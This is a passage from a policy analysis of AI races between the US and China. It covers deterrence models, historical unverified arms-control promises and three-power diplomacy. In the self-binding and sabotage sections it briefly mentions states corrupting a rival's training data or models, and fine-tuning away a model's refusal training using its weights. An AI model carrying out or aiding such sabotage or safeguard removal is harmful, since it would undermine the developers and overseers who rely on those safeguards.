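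Other recent models also make restraint depend on the size of the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to the model could create conditions for cooperation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms and think their results might apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible in their model when the leading firm's capability outruns a safety standard that improves at a steady pace. If the danger is low, only racing can last. If it is high, a mutual race cannot last, but keeping capability in step with the safety standard can. At intermediate levels of danger, either can last.

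Their formulas also show when racing each other becomes worse for both firms than keeping pace with safety. If racing together would raise profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances half as fast as capability, this happens when the constant risk of disaster passes 5 per cent a year. But within the middle range, the firms can keep racing even when both would be better off slowing down.

### Expecting to deal again

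A state that would gain from a breach today may still comply if discovery would cost it more later. Return to the prisoners' dilemma with T = 3.2, and let *d* be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. Cheating for one period gains it T − C. Let *p* be the chance that the breach comes to light, after which both states race for ever. The cheat then loses C − R in every later period, a stream worth *d*(C − R)/(1 − *d*) today. It does at least as well by complying when

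*pd*(C − R)/(1 − *d*) ≥ T − C, which means *p* ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − C)/[*d*(C − R)].

At *d* = 0.9, a state that cheats risks losing 13.5 to gain 0.7, so a 5 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. At *d* = 0.5, it risks losing only 1.5, so the chance has to be 47 per cent. These thresholds are the same for a state that plans to cheat in every period until its rival finds out. In Gan's single-period model, with the same payoffs, the chance of discovery has to be 32 per cent.

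The weight *d* includes the chance that the relationship will last. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, but sees a 40 per cent chance each year that a new leader will abandon the deal anyway. Its *d* is then 0.54, and the required chance of discovery is 40 per cent. The United States and China may hold summits for decades, but an American president can expect to attend only a few of them.

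Racing for ever is a harsh response to what might be a false alarm. If the two states instead returned to restraint after five periods, the required chance of discovery at *d* = 0.9 would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. That higher requirement may be worth accepting so that the states can recover from a mistake.

If *p* is zero, patience does not help, because an undetected breach has no consequences. A promise about how an army uses software may be close to this case, at least until a war. Repetition also fails when one breach can decide the contest. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a breach gives the cheat lasting control, worth 3.2 in every later period. If the breach fails, the rival discovers it with probability *p*. At *d* = 0.9, *p* then has to be 57 per cent instead of 5 to deter cheating. Once the chance of a decisive breach passes about 65 per cent, even certain discovery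 of failed attempts would not deter cheating.

Caring about the future also makes it harder for states to agree on terms, as Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, states first bargain over a deal and then enforce it in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. The more they value the future, the easier enforcement becomes, but the more each gains by holding out for better terms, because it will benefit from them for longer. He found evidence in trade and arms control negotiations that this incentive to hold out may help explain their damaging standoffs.

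Suppose a deal would produce gains of 1 a year for ever, and a state can take half now or hold out for a year and get 60 per cent. With a discount factor of *d* = 0.9, accepting is worth 5 and holding out is worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, so the state holds out. At *d* = 0.5, accepting is worth 1 and holding out only 0.6, so it accepts. If both states are patient and hold out, they may spend years racing over the terms of a deal that would have been easy to enforce.

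Shorter deals reduce the gain from holding out. If the terms lasted only two years, the patient state would get 0.95 from accepting now and 0.54 from waiting and then getting one year at the better rate, so it would accept. This is one advantage of a renewable truce like the one on minerals and tariffs, although each renewal gives both sides another chance to bargain.

### Small steps and visible goods

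Splitting an exchange into steps limits the loss from any one breach. In the earlier example, a state gave up 4 by issuing chip licences in return for a promise worth 10. It could instead issue the licences in four quarterly batches, giving up 1 with each, and stop if it found a breach. Each batch would be worth 1.25 to the other state, which would give up 0.75 by complying for a quarter. The other state would gain 2 by keeping its promise all year, but only 1.25 by cheating in the first quarter if the breach was found before the next batch.

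These figures change if breaches stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new capabilities inside the company for a fixed time before a rival can see them. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. With quarterly batches and a six-month delay, the licensing state would issue two batches before seeing evidence of a breach. A cheater would collect 2.5, more than the 2 it would gain from a full year of honesty. If nobody ever discovered the breach, it would collect all four batches, so issuing them in steps would give no protection.

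Longer steps allow more time for evidence to appear, but they also put more at stake in each exchange. Smaller batches reduce that stake, but a batch may be too small to be worth three months of restraint.

A known final step causes a different problem. In the last quarter, the state that made the promise has no further batches to lose, so it gains by cheating. The licensing state foresees this and withholds the last batch. That makes the third batch the last, and the same reasoning then applies to it and to each earlier batch. An arrangement with no fixed end avoids the problem as long as both sides think renewal is likely.

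The steps also have to be reversible. A chip keeps working after its owner's government loses its licences, whereas a customer who rents compute loses access when the provider ends the contract. Rented compute may therefore be safer to trade for an AI promise, although nobody can take back a model already trained on it. Washington instead limited remote access in November 2026.

Governments can increase the penalty for a breach by linking an AI promise to trade in goods that both sides can see. If discovery also reduced the cheat's payoff by 1.5 a period through lost trade, the chance of discovery needed to deter a breach at *d* = 0.5 would fall from 47 to 23 per cent. Linkage can't deter a breach that has no chance of discovery. The threat to cut trade must also be believable, and a government that depends on its rival's minerals might tolerate one suspicious training run to avoid a shortage.

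### Costly signals and self-binding

A state on course for a large lead must persuade a frightened rival that it will not abuse its power. Patell and Guest model a state A that will soon gain a decisive advantage and a state B that can attack first or wait. B doesn't know whether A is restrained, with nothing to gain from dominating B, or aggressive. For illustration, suppose that war now would lower each side's payoff by 2 and that domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive A.

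A could try to prove its good intentions by spending money it can't recover. A restrained A would pay up to 2 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 12, because it would avoid the war and then gain 10 from domination. If the price rose, the restrained state would therefore be the first to stop paying. Patell and Guest conclude that such sunk costs cannot reassure B, and that costs spread over future years fail for the same reason if A must pay them whatever it does.

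A penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise is more useful. If the penalty for domination were at least 10, even an aggressive A would gain nothing from dominating, and B could wait without knowing A's true intentions. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

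Patell and Guest see more promise in material penalties. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Washington would eventually get deposited money back, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely while remaining in use. Since AI could make the United States rich enough to ignore the loss, Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts, which would not become more plentiful. A dominant state might also take its property back by force, unless the host destroyed it at the first sign of an attack.

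A stronger form of self-binding would make domination impossible or nearly so. Developers could build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities or refused to use them against other countries. Patell and Guest think both would be very hard to guarantee. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse, and a model that is good only at research could still help invent a weapon. B would also need to know that A had no secret systems and that each new generation of AI kept the same limits.

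Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. These would work only if they made up a large enough part of a state's arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. Another device would automatically disable American assets after an American first strike, much as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed UN sanctions to return automatically. If its sensors mistook an accident for a first strike, the device would disable those assets by mistake. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

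Some of the proposals need no new technology. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop using a special status that limits what it tells Congress about its most secret programmes, at least for weapons developed with AI. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to strike first, although the wording would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That wording might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

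Measures like these could also alarm the rival they are meant to calm, because it could see new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough but think several together might reassure a moderately worried rival. Their proposals also rely on American institutions that outsiders can watch. Patell and Guest leave open how China could bind itself, which matters for any mutual promise.

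### Threats of sabotage

A state that has little reason to trust a rival's promise can try to make a breakout fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will act to stop a rival from racing towards dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and could then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or model. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten other targets.

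The threat of sabotage lowers a state's expected payoff from a breakout. With Gan's payoffs, the chance of failure needed to deter the state would fall from 32 to 22 per cent if sabotage left it with 0 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this standoff the default and say it needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it may be the default, but that states might carry out sabotage as well as threaten it.

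The threat of sabotage can deter only if the threatening state finds the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt partly because nobody could verify it, yet deterrence by sabotage, which they propose instead, needs much of the same information. They reply that spies can gather it without the target's consent, and that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, and AI systems acting as inspectors might one day confirm that a site was obeying the rules without revealing anything else.

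They also doubt that a state could protect a project by putting it underground. Building the data centre there could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. These replies are more convincing for a huge project at a known company than for a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten found that a state could hide a large site, which is a problem for sabotage as well as for treaties.

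Retaliation could turn a cyberattack into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spell out in advance how they would escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They also recommend improving cyberattacks so that states don't need to use missiles, and building data centres away from cities. Inspections would help states spare data centres that serve only ordinary customers.

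Secrecy works against some of this advice. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for sabotage. But a sabotaged state that blames a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. States may also mistake real software faults for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

*The Manhattan Trap* also warns that a state may be more willing to launch an attack if it thinks it can keep the attack limited. The paper cites a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the estimates. Nobody has yet tested the threat between two nuclear powers.

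Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the danger of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, so that they can build more capable AI without provoking an attack. Until then, deterrence also depends on an unchecked promise not to sabotage states that cooperate. Patell and Guest, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, point out that a threat works only if the target believes it will be left alone when it cooperates. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to hold back, and it cannot verify what its rival's hackers are planning.

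## What happened to earlier promises that could not be checked?

Governments have relied before on promises they could not check. Four examples are a halt to nuclear tests, a ban on biological weapons, the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons and a pledge to stop commercial hacking. By contrast, the negotiators of SALT I, a pair of US-Soviet arms agreements from 1972, mostly limited things that were visible to satellites.

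### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they tried to negotiate a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Other countries could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but they might miss a small one underground, and preparations for a test were even harder to detect.

The pause lasted almost three years. On the evening of 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. In October it set off two bombs with estimated yields of thirty and fifty megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening, Washington knew of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels. The warning seems to have been short, since the White House released its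 response about two hours after the Soviet broadcast.

Soviet preparations had started much earlier. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records a Dr Scoville's estimate at a meeting that the Soviet Union had probably been organising the tests since the spring, with a heavy build-up in the north from July. He said Soviet weapons designers had obviously been working hard since 1958. The moratorium did not forbid such preparations, so a state could keep its promise for years and still be ready for a large series of tests on the day it abandoned that promise.

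The United States was making plans too. The State Department's *List of Documents* shows that President John F. Kennedy approved larger laboratory experiments on 7 August, and that the White House asked for a standby test plan the next day. Other papers from that month discuss a possible American announcement. Washington may therefore have been thinking of ending the pause too when Moscow ended it.

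Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the United States carried out a small one in Nevada later that month. The response was quick but weak. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it would be hard to test effectively and fast enough underground. But the United States did not need to match the Soviet tests at once. The White House (1961) expressed complete confidence in the size of the American stockpile.

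The experience made Washington reluctant to accept informal pauses. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, "We have no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing." The treaty that followed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. The National Security Archive, a US research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

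The moratorium is weak evidence about secret cheating, because the Soviet Union announced what it was doing. It is better evidence that one side can use a pause to prepare for when the pause ends.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. The treaty bans the development, production and transfer of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The United States gave up little by joining, since it had renounced these weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union continued a large programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian. By one estimate the programme employed up to 65,000 people at dozens of secret sites.

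Outsiders had some clues. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed natural causes. US intelligence analysts argued from 1980 that weapons research was responsible, but some American allies criticised the claim, according to The Washington Post's *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). In 1984 the US government publicly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a senior State Department official's review of 35 years of American findings.

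Better evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in autumn 1992, according to slides by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Pasechnik left more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Even then, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, "ducked" the issue when the United States raised it, a US official said in remarks published by the Federation of American Scientists.

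After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, issued a decree in April 1992 declaring germ-weapon programmes illegal. By June he had acknowledged that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A US official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) called the programme "a 20-year Soviet violation".

After the admission, Russia told Britain and the United States in September 1992 that it had closed its testing site, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. The treaty permits defensive research, so outsiders still had to judge what the remaining scientists were doing.

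American judgements have shifted since then. In reports quoted by Ford, the United States judged in 2005 that Russia still had an offensive programme, but in 2010 found no sign of illegal purposes in the research the report covered. In 2020 it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed the old programme or converted it to peaceful use. Russia says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Members of the convention still had verification on their agenda in August 2025, half a century after the treaty took effect.

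Of the four unchecked promises, this one failed most clearly. But inspections might have failed too, because laboratories that make medicines have much of the equipment and expertise that a weapons programme needs. For most of the 1980s, Washington correctly suspected the programme but could neither prove it existed nor stop it.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American tactical nuclear weapons, mostly short-range weapons for use in battle. The United States would eliminate the ground-launched ones, take all nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev announced largely matching cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin repeated the pledge for Russia in January 1992. Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that these were political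 statements with no legal force and no means of verification.

The unverified promises that Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 led to the removal of at least 25,000 tactical nuclear weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Both governments had strong reasons of their own to make the cut. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup, and both feared losing control of weapons scattered across its republics. A nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. Both governments also expected to save money. America's military chiefs had proposed giving up even more weapons at sea, but civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on keeping some warheads in storage.

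Gorbachev also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist. The two sides were left with promises worded so loosely that each could believe it was keeping its word. Both had said they would move some warheads into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the bases that housed the missiles, ships and aircraft. The Russians took it to mean any store run by a particular department of their defence ministry, and many of those stores were at the bases.

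The pledges set percentage cuts but did not include the number of weapons each side started with. Russia said in 2004 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent. An unofficial estimate puts the Soviet stockpile in 1991 at almost 22,000, so a cut of that size would have left about 5,500. A Russian general said in 2007 that the pledges had required a cut of only 64 per cent. On the same estimate, the two percentages differ by about 2,400 warheads. That is more than Russia's current stock of tactical warheads, which the State Department puts at 1,000 to 2,000 and outside groups at 1,477, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

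Russia's statements did not reliably match its actions. In late 2004 it said it was no longer bound by the pledges, but Sokov and Potter think it completed the cuts two or three years later. In a February 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States accused Russia of violating the pledges, and Russia replied that they remained fully relevant. The State Department repeated the accusation in a 2020 report, quoted by Ford, because Russia's ground forces had kept missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Satellite photographs of such a missile cannot show which kind of warhead it would carry.

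The withdrawals show that unverified pledges can accompany very large cuts that outlast friendly relations, but not how much the pledges contributed to those cuts. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and might have scrapped many of the weapons anyway.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. Companies could collect some of the evidence themselves by looking for intruders on their networks, but it was harder to establish who had sent the intruders and why.

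The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, a US security company that investigated such break-ins. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks, by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

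FireEye gave the pledge much less credit, because the fall had begun more than a year earlier. It pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had also publicly exposed Chinese hacking groups, and in May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the press reported that his administration was preparing to use them.

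The monthly figures are still consistent with the pledge having had some effect. The count dropped by about 30 between April 2014 and July 2015, and by at least 35 between then and May 2016. Some of the later drop came before the two presidents met, and FireEye suspected that China had arranged a lull to avoid embarrassment during the visit. The effect of the pledge is nearly impossible to separate from that of the threat of sanctions, since Beijing may have made the pledge to avoid them.

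FireEye could find intruders only on networks it could see, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful. Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and FireEye called the remaining threat "less voluminous but more focused".

Those break-ins did not necessarily violate the promise. The hackers often took information, such as navigation technology, that could have helped either an army or a company. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, which probably included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers. China had promised not to "knowingly" support theft, so it could say that it did not know what these groups were doing.

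In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology service companies and their clients. It linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. US officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment, and China denied the charges. The two countries were by then in a trade war, and China may have seen less reason to hold back once it faced American economic penalties anyway.

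### What SALT I counted

SALT I produced two agreements in 1972: the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement on the missiles themselves. The interim agreement barred each side from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. Its protocol allowed up to 710 launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones. Missile silos and submarines are large and take a long time to build, so each side could count the other's by satellite. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its own launchers from them.

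The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III, whose three warheads could each hit a separate target, and by 1975 it had 550 of these missiles. Because each one replaced a single-warhead missile, they added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. The Soviet Union soon followed. The agreement left warheads out partly because satellites could not see inside the nose of a missile, and partly because the United States was ahead in this technology and had little wish to give it up.

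States sometimes broke agreements even when others could see the breach. The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. Washington warned that it would sign no new agreements on strategic arms or missile defence until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviet foreign minister eventually admitted "a clear violation", and by 1991 dismantling had begun, according to Ford. In their 1984 report, American officials had accused Moscow of violating both the ABM Treaty and the biological weapons ban. Moscow could settle the radar dispute by tearing the radar down in view of American satellites, but it had no equally convincing way to show that a biological weapons programme had ended.

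Later treaties added inspections and data exchanges, which also depended on continued consent. Ford wrote in 2020 that Russia had consistently complied with its agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that in February 2023 Russia stopped sending all the data required by New START, the last of these agreements. After the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, although a Kremlin spokesman told reporters it was "hard to imagine any informal extension", according to PBS News.

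### Comparing the cases

| Case | Value of cheating | Visibility of a breach | Speed of response | Did both sides want the restraint anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Moderate: better weapons, but large arsenals already existed | High for tests in the atmosphere, low for preparations | Weeks | For a time |
| Biological weapons ban | High in Moscow's view, judging by the size of its programme | Low: the first major defector came after fourteen years | Over a decade | The US did; the Soviet Union did not |
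| Withdrawals of 1991 | Low at the time | Low | Slow: US officials voiced doubts in 2006 and alleged a violation in 2018 | Yes |
| Commercial hacking pledge | High for companies that received secrets | Partial: victims could find intruders but not always their sponsors | Months or years | Doubtful in China's case |
| SALT I limits on launchers | Low: extra warheads were cheaper than extra silos | High | Years in the case of the radar | Mostly |

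The withdrawals of 1991 were almost as hard to check as the biological weapons ban, yet the withdrawals produced huge cuts while the ban served as cover for a secret programme. Visibility alone therefore does not explain the results. The clearest difference is that both sides wanted the withdrawals, while only the United States wanted to give up biological weapons. This fits the earlier argument that a state is most likely to keep an unchecked promise when it would gain nothing by breaking it.

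Ford offers another explanation, that Moscow's compliance has followed the political climate, improving as the Cold War ended and worsening again from the 2000s. If he is right, unchecked promises are least dependable when relations are bad, which is when governments most need them. But Ford was arguing for strict verification in new talks, and his evidence consists of American findings, which Moscow often disputed.

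Some of those findings began as suspicions that turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s, US reports raised concerns that the Soviet Union was exceeding an agreed limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. The two countries began joint verification experiments in 1987, and according to Ford, these showed that the Soviets had not been cheating. An honest state can therefore remain under suspicion for years if it cannot show that it is complying.

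These five cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often unchecked promises hold. They are well-known cases that illustrate different outcomes, and they cannot include a breach that nobody discovered. Four involve Moscow and only one involves Beijing. It is also unclear how to score the test moratorium, which held for almost three years before it failed. Even if two of the five counted as successes and the cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

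### What carries over to AI

The lesson about preparation applies almost unchanged to a pause in AI training. Each state could go on buying chips, building data centres and trying out ideas on small models, and its rival would see full compliance until a large run began. Similarly, in Gan's model, growing stocks of chips shorten the response window even though nobody has cheated.

A secret AI project could also hide among ordinary civilian work, as the Soviet biological programme did, but defectors might be less help in exposing it. A fourteen-year wait for a defector is far longer than the twelve months the leader has to respond at the start of Gan's pause. An AI project would also need far fewer people than the tens of thousands in the Soviet programme, so fewer could talk. However, many AI researchers work for private companies and can change jobs more easily than Soviet weapons scientists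 could.

The withdrawals of 1991 are a poor guide to promises about AI models. A state needs a factory and time to rebuild a dismantled warhead, but a state that deletes a model can keep a copy on a small drive and load it again whenever it likes. A dispute like the one over "central storage" is easier to imagine, and Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding already leave room for one.

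The hacking pledge is the most similar to a promise about AI, because it involved the same two governments, software, and private groups whose ties to the state were unclear. Victims of hacking could also look for evidence, as could a developer if a rival broke a promise not to distil its models. But a secret training run has no victim to notice it, and a change to weapons software might have none until a war.

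SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. An agreement that counted only chips would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms, like extra warheads, let a state get more from equipment it has already declared. The United States needed about five years to deploy its 550 Minuteman IIIs, and each one at most tripled the number of warheads a silo could deliver. A developer could install a better algorithm in all its data centres within days, and satellites would not detect the change.

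AI may also leave less time to recover from a broken promise. The American arsenal could still deter an attack after the Soviet tests of 1961, so Kennedy could begin with one small underground explosion and take months to prepare larger ones. A government that discovered a rival's secret advance in AI could take that long to respond only if its existing weapons still deterred an attack and the rival's lead was not growing too fast to close.

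## When does a great power gain by dealing with one rival while keeping ties with another?

The models so far mostly involve only two states. A state that can turn to a third power if talks fail needs a deal less, so its rival may have to offer it more. Good relations with both sides of a dispute can therefore be valuable, provided neither side comes to see them as a betrayal.

### Patterns among three powers

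Dittmer (1981), in *The Strategic Triangle*, analysed the United States, the Soviet Union and China as three players in a single game. For a strategic triangle to exist, he argued, each state must recognise that all three matter strategically, and relations between any two must depend on each one's relations with the third.

He named the possible patterns after love affairs. In a *ménage à trois*, all three states are on good terms. In a stable marriage, two are partners and exclude the third. In a romantic triangle, one state, the pivot, plays its two suitors off against each other.

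A state that has good relations with two mutual enemies is in the best position, because each enemy fears losing it to the other. It can ask both for concessions, and they are unlikely to combine against it. In a "stable marriage", two states are partners and both are hostile to the third, so neither has another state to turn to if the partnership deteriorates. Three friendly states may all be safer, but none of them can profit from a quarrel between the other two.

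Dittmer attributes shifts in these patterns to states' attempts to preserve an arrangement through a treaty or a common ideology, and to the crises that test those commitments. He deliberately leaves out domestic politics, so his analysis does not address how long voters or a legislature would tolerate a leader's friendship with an enemy.

### What an alternative is worth

A simple example illustrates the pivot's advantage. Suppose A and B can create a surplus of 10 by making a deal. Each must get at least its outside option, meaning what it could get without the deal, and they split the rest equally. If neither has an outside option, each gets 5.

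Suppose that A could make a deal worth 4 to it with a third power if its talks with B failed. A will then accept no less than 4 from B, and the two split the remaining 6 equally, so A gets 7 and B gets 3. The alternative raises A's share from 5 to 7, even though A never uses it.

| Who could turn to the third power? | A's outside option | B's outside option | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
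| Neither | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A, the pivot | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The third row is closest to the *ménage à trois*. A has the same alternative as in the second row, but it gains no advantage over B, because B also has an alternative.

The alternative helps A only if A would give it up by dealing with B. If the third power would provide the same benefits either way, B has no reason to compensate A for them, and the split stays at 5 each. A pivot therefore gains leverage from the further deals it could still make with the third power, but not from old friendship alone.

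B must also believe in the alternative. If B only half believes in it and treats it as worth 2, they split the remaining 8 equally and A gets 6. A will still accept, since 6 is more than the 4 it could really get elsewhere, but it gains only half as much from the tactic.

The third power may also object to A's dealings with B. By playing the two against each other, A gains 2 if B fully believes in the alternative and 1 if B half believes in it. If the third power responds by withdrawing other benefits worth more than that gain, A ends up worse off than if it had not tried.

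### Concessions that divide rivals

A state can also deal with one rival to keep it from joining another, which political scientists call a wedge strategy. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter use selective accommodation, meaning concessions to one potential enemy so that it stays out of a conflict with the main one. A defender can use these concessions to concentrate on its greatest threat, and an aggressor can use them to break up a coalition that would block it.

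Crawford compares a failed attempt to accommodate a rival with a more successful one. Britain tried to accommodate Italy in the late 1930s, even recognising its conquest of Ethiopia, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940. Germany was more successful in 1939, when it offered the Soviet Union a share of eastern Europe. The Soviet Union stayed out of the war against Germany until Germany invaded it in 1941.

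Britain had more success with Spain, whose dictator, Francisco Franco, owed his victory in the civil war partly to German and Italian help. Spain nevertheless stayed out of the Second World War. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* concludes that British policy was a necessary and immediate cause of this surprising choice. For the wedge to work, Britain only had to keep Spain out of the war, not make it an ally.

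*The Power to Divide* (Crawford 2022) argues that wedge strategies work best when a state can credibly accommodate its enemy's allies or likely allies. This condition is demanding because the target must value what the state offers more than the alliance and must expect to receive it. A state with too little to offer may threaten the target instead, which can make the alliance more burdensome but can also drive its members closer together.

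### The opening to Beijing and the Moscow summit

The usual example of successful triangular diplomacy is President Richard Nixon's dealings with China and the Soviet Union in 1971 and 1972. The two communist powers had already split, and their troops had fought on the border in the spring of 1969. Dittmer quotes the scholar Coral Bell's account that the Soviets apparently hinted to American officials that they were considering a strike on China, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The Americans rebuffed the hint and let Beijing know about it.

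Beijing therefore had a strong reason of its own to talk to Washington. Dittmer cites a study which concludes that fear of a Soviet attack was the most important cause of China's new foreign policy, though he also cites research that qualifies this.

In July 1971 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, flew secretly to Beijing, and Nixon then announced that he would visit China himself. Moscow, which had been putting off an American request for a summit, invited Nixon in August. He went to Beijing in February 1972 and to Moscow in May, where he signed the SALT I agreements on missiles and missile defences. The Soviet leaders received him even though he had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks earlier.

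This sequence fits the theory well. The United States was talking to two enemies, the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union had kept it waiting, but moved faster once China looked like a real alternative. In his memoirs, Kissinger gave much of the credit to the opening to Beijing, though he was describing the success of his own policy.

The triangle had less effect on the treaties themselves. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing strategic arms since November 1969, and the two governments announced the outline of a deal in May 1971, before Kissinger's trip. Dittmer notes that at a party congress that year, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had also dropped the call to preserve Soviet superiority and defined the aim of the talks as equal security for both sides. Moscow also wanted trade and a settlement in Europe. Historians can more safely credit the opening with bringing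 the invitation forward than with producing the agreements, and they still disagree about how much difference it made.

The policy harmed other American relationships. Japan, an ally, learned of Nixon's planned visit only shortly before the public did. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations to Beijing that October.

The United States gained from both rivals, but China also became suspicious of its dealings with Moscow. Kissinger tried to prevent this by briefing Chinese officials on his talks with the Soviets and giving them intelligence about Soviet forces. Yet in 1975 Mao Zedong complained to him that the United States was using China's shoulders to leap to Moscow.

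### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump also met each of the others separately that day. The three-way meeting lasted about an hour and a half.

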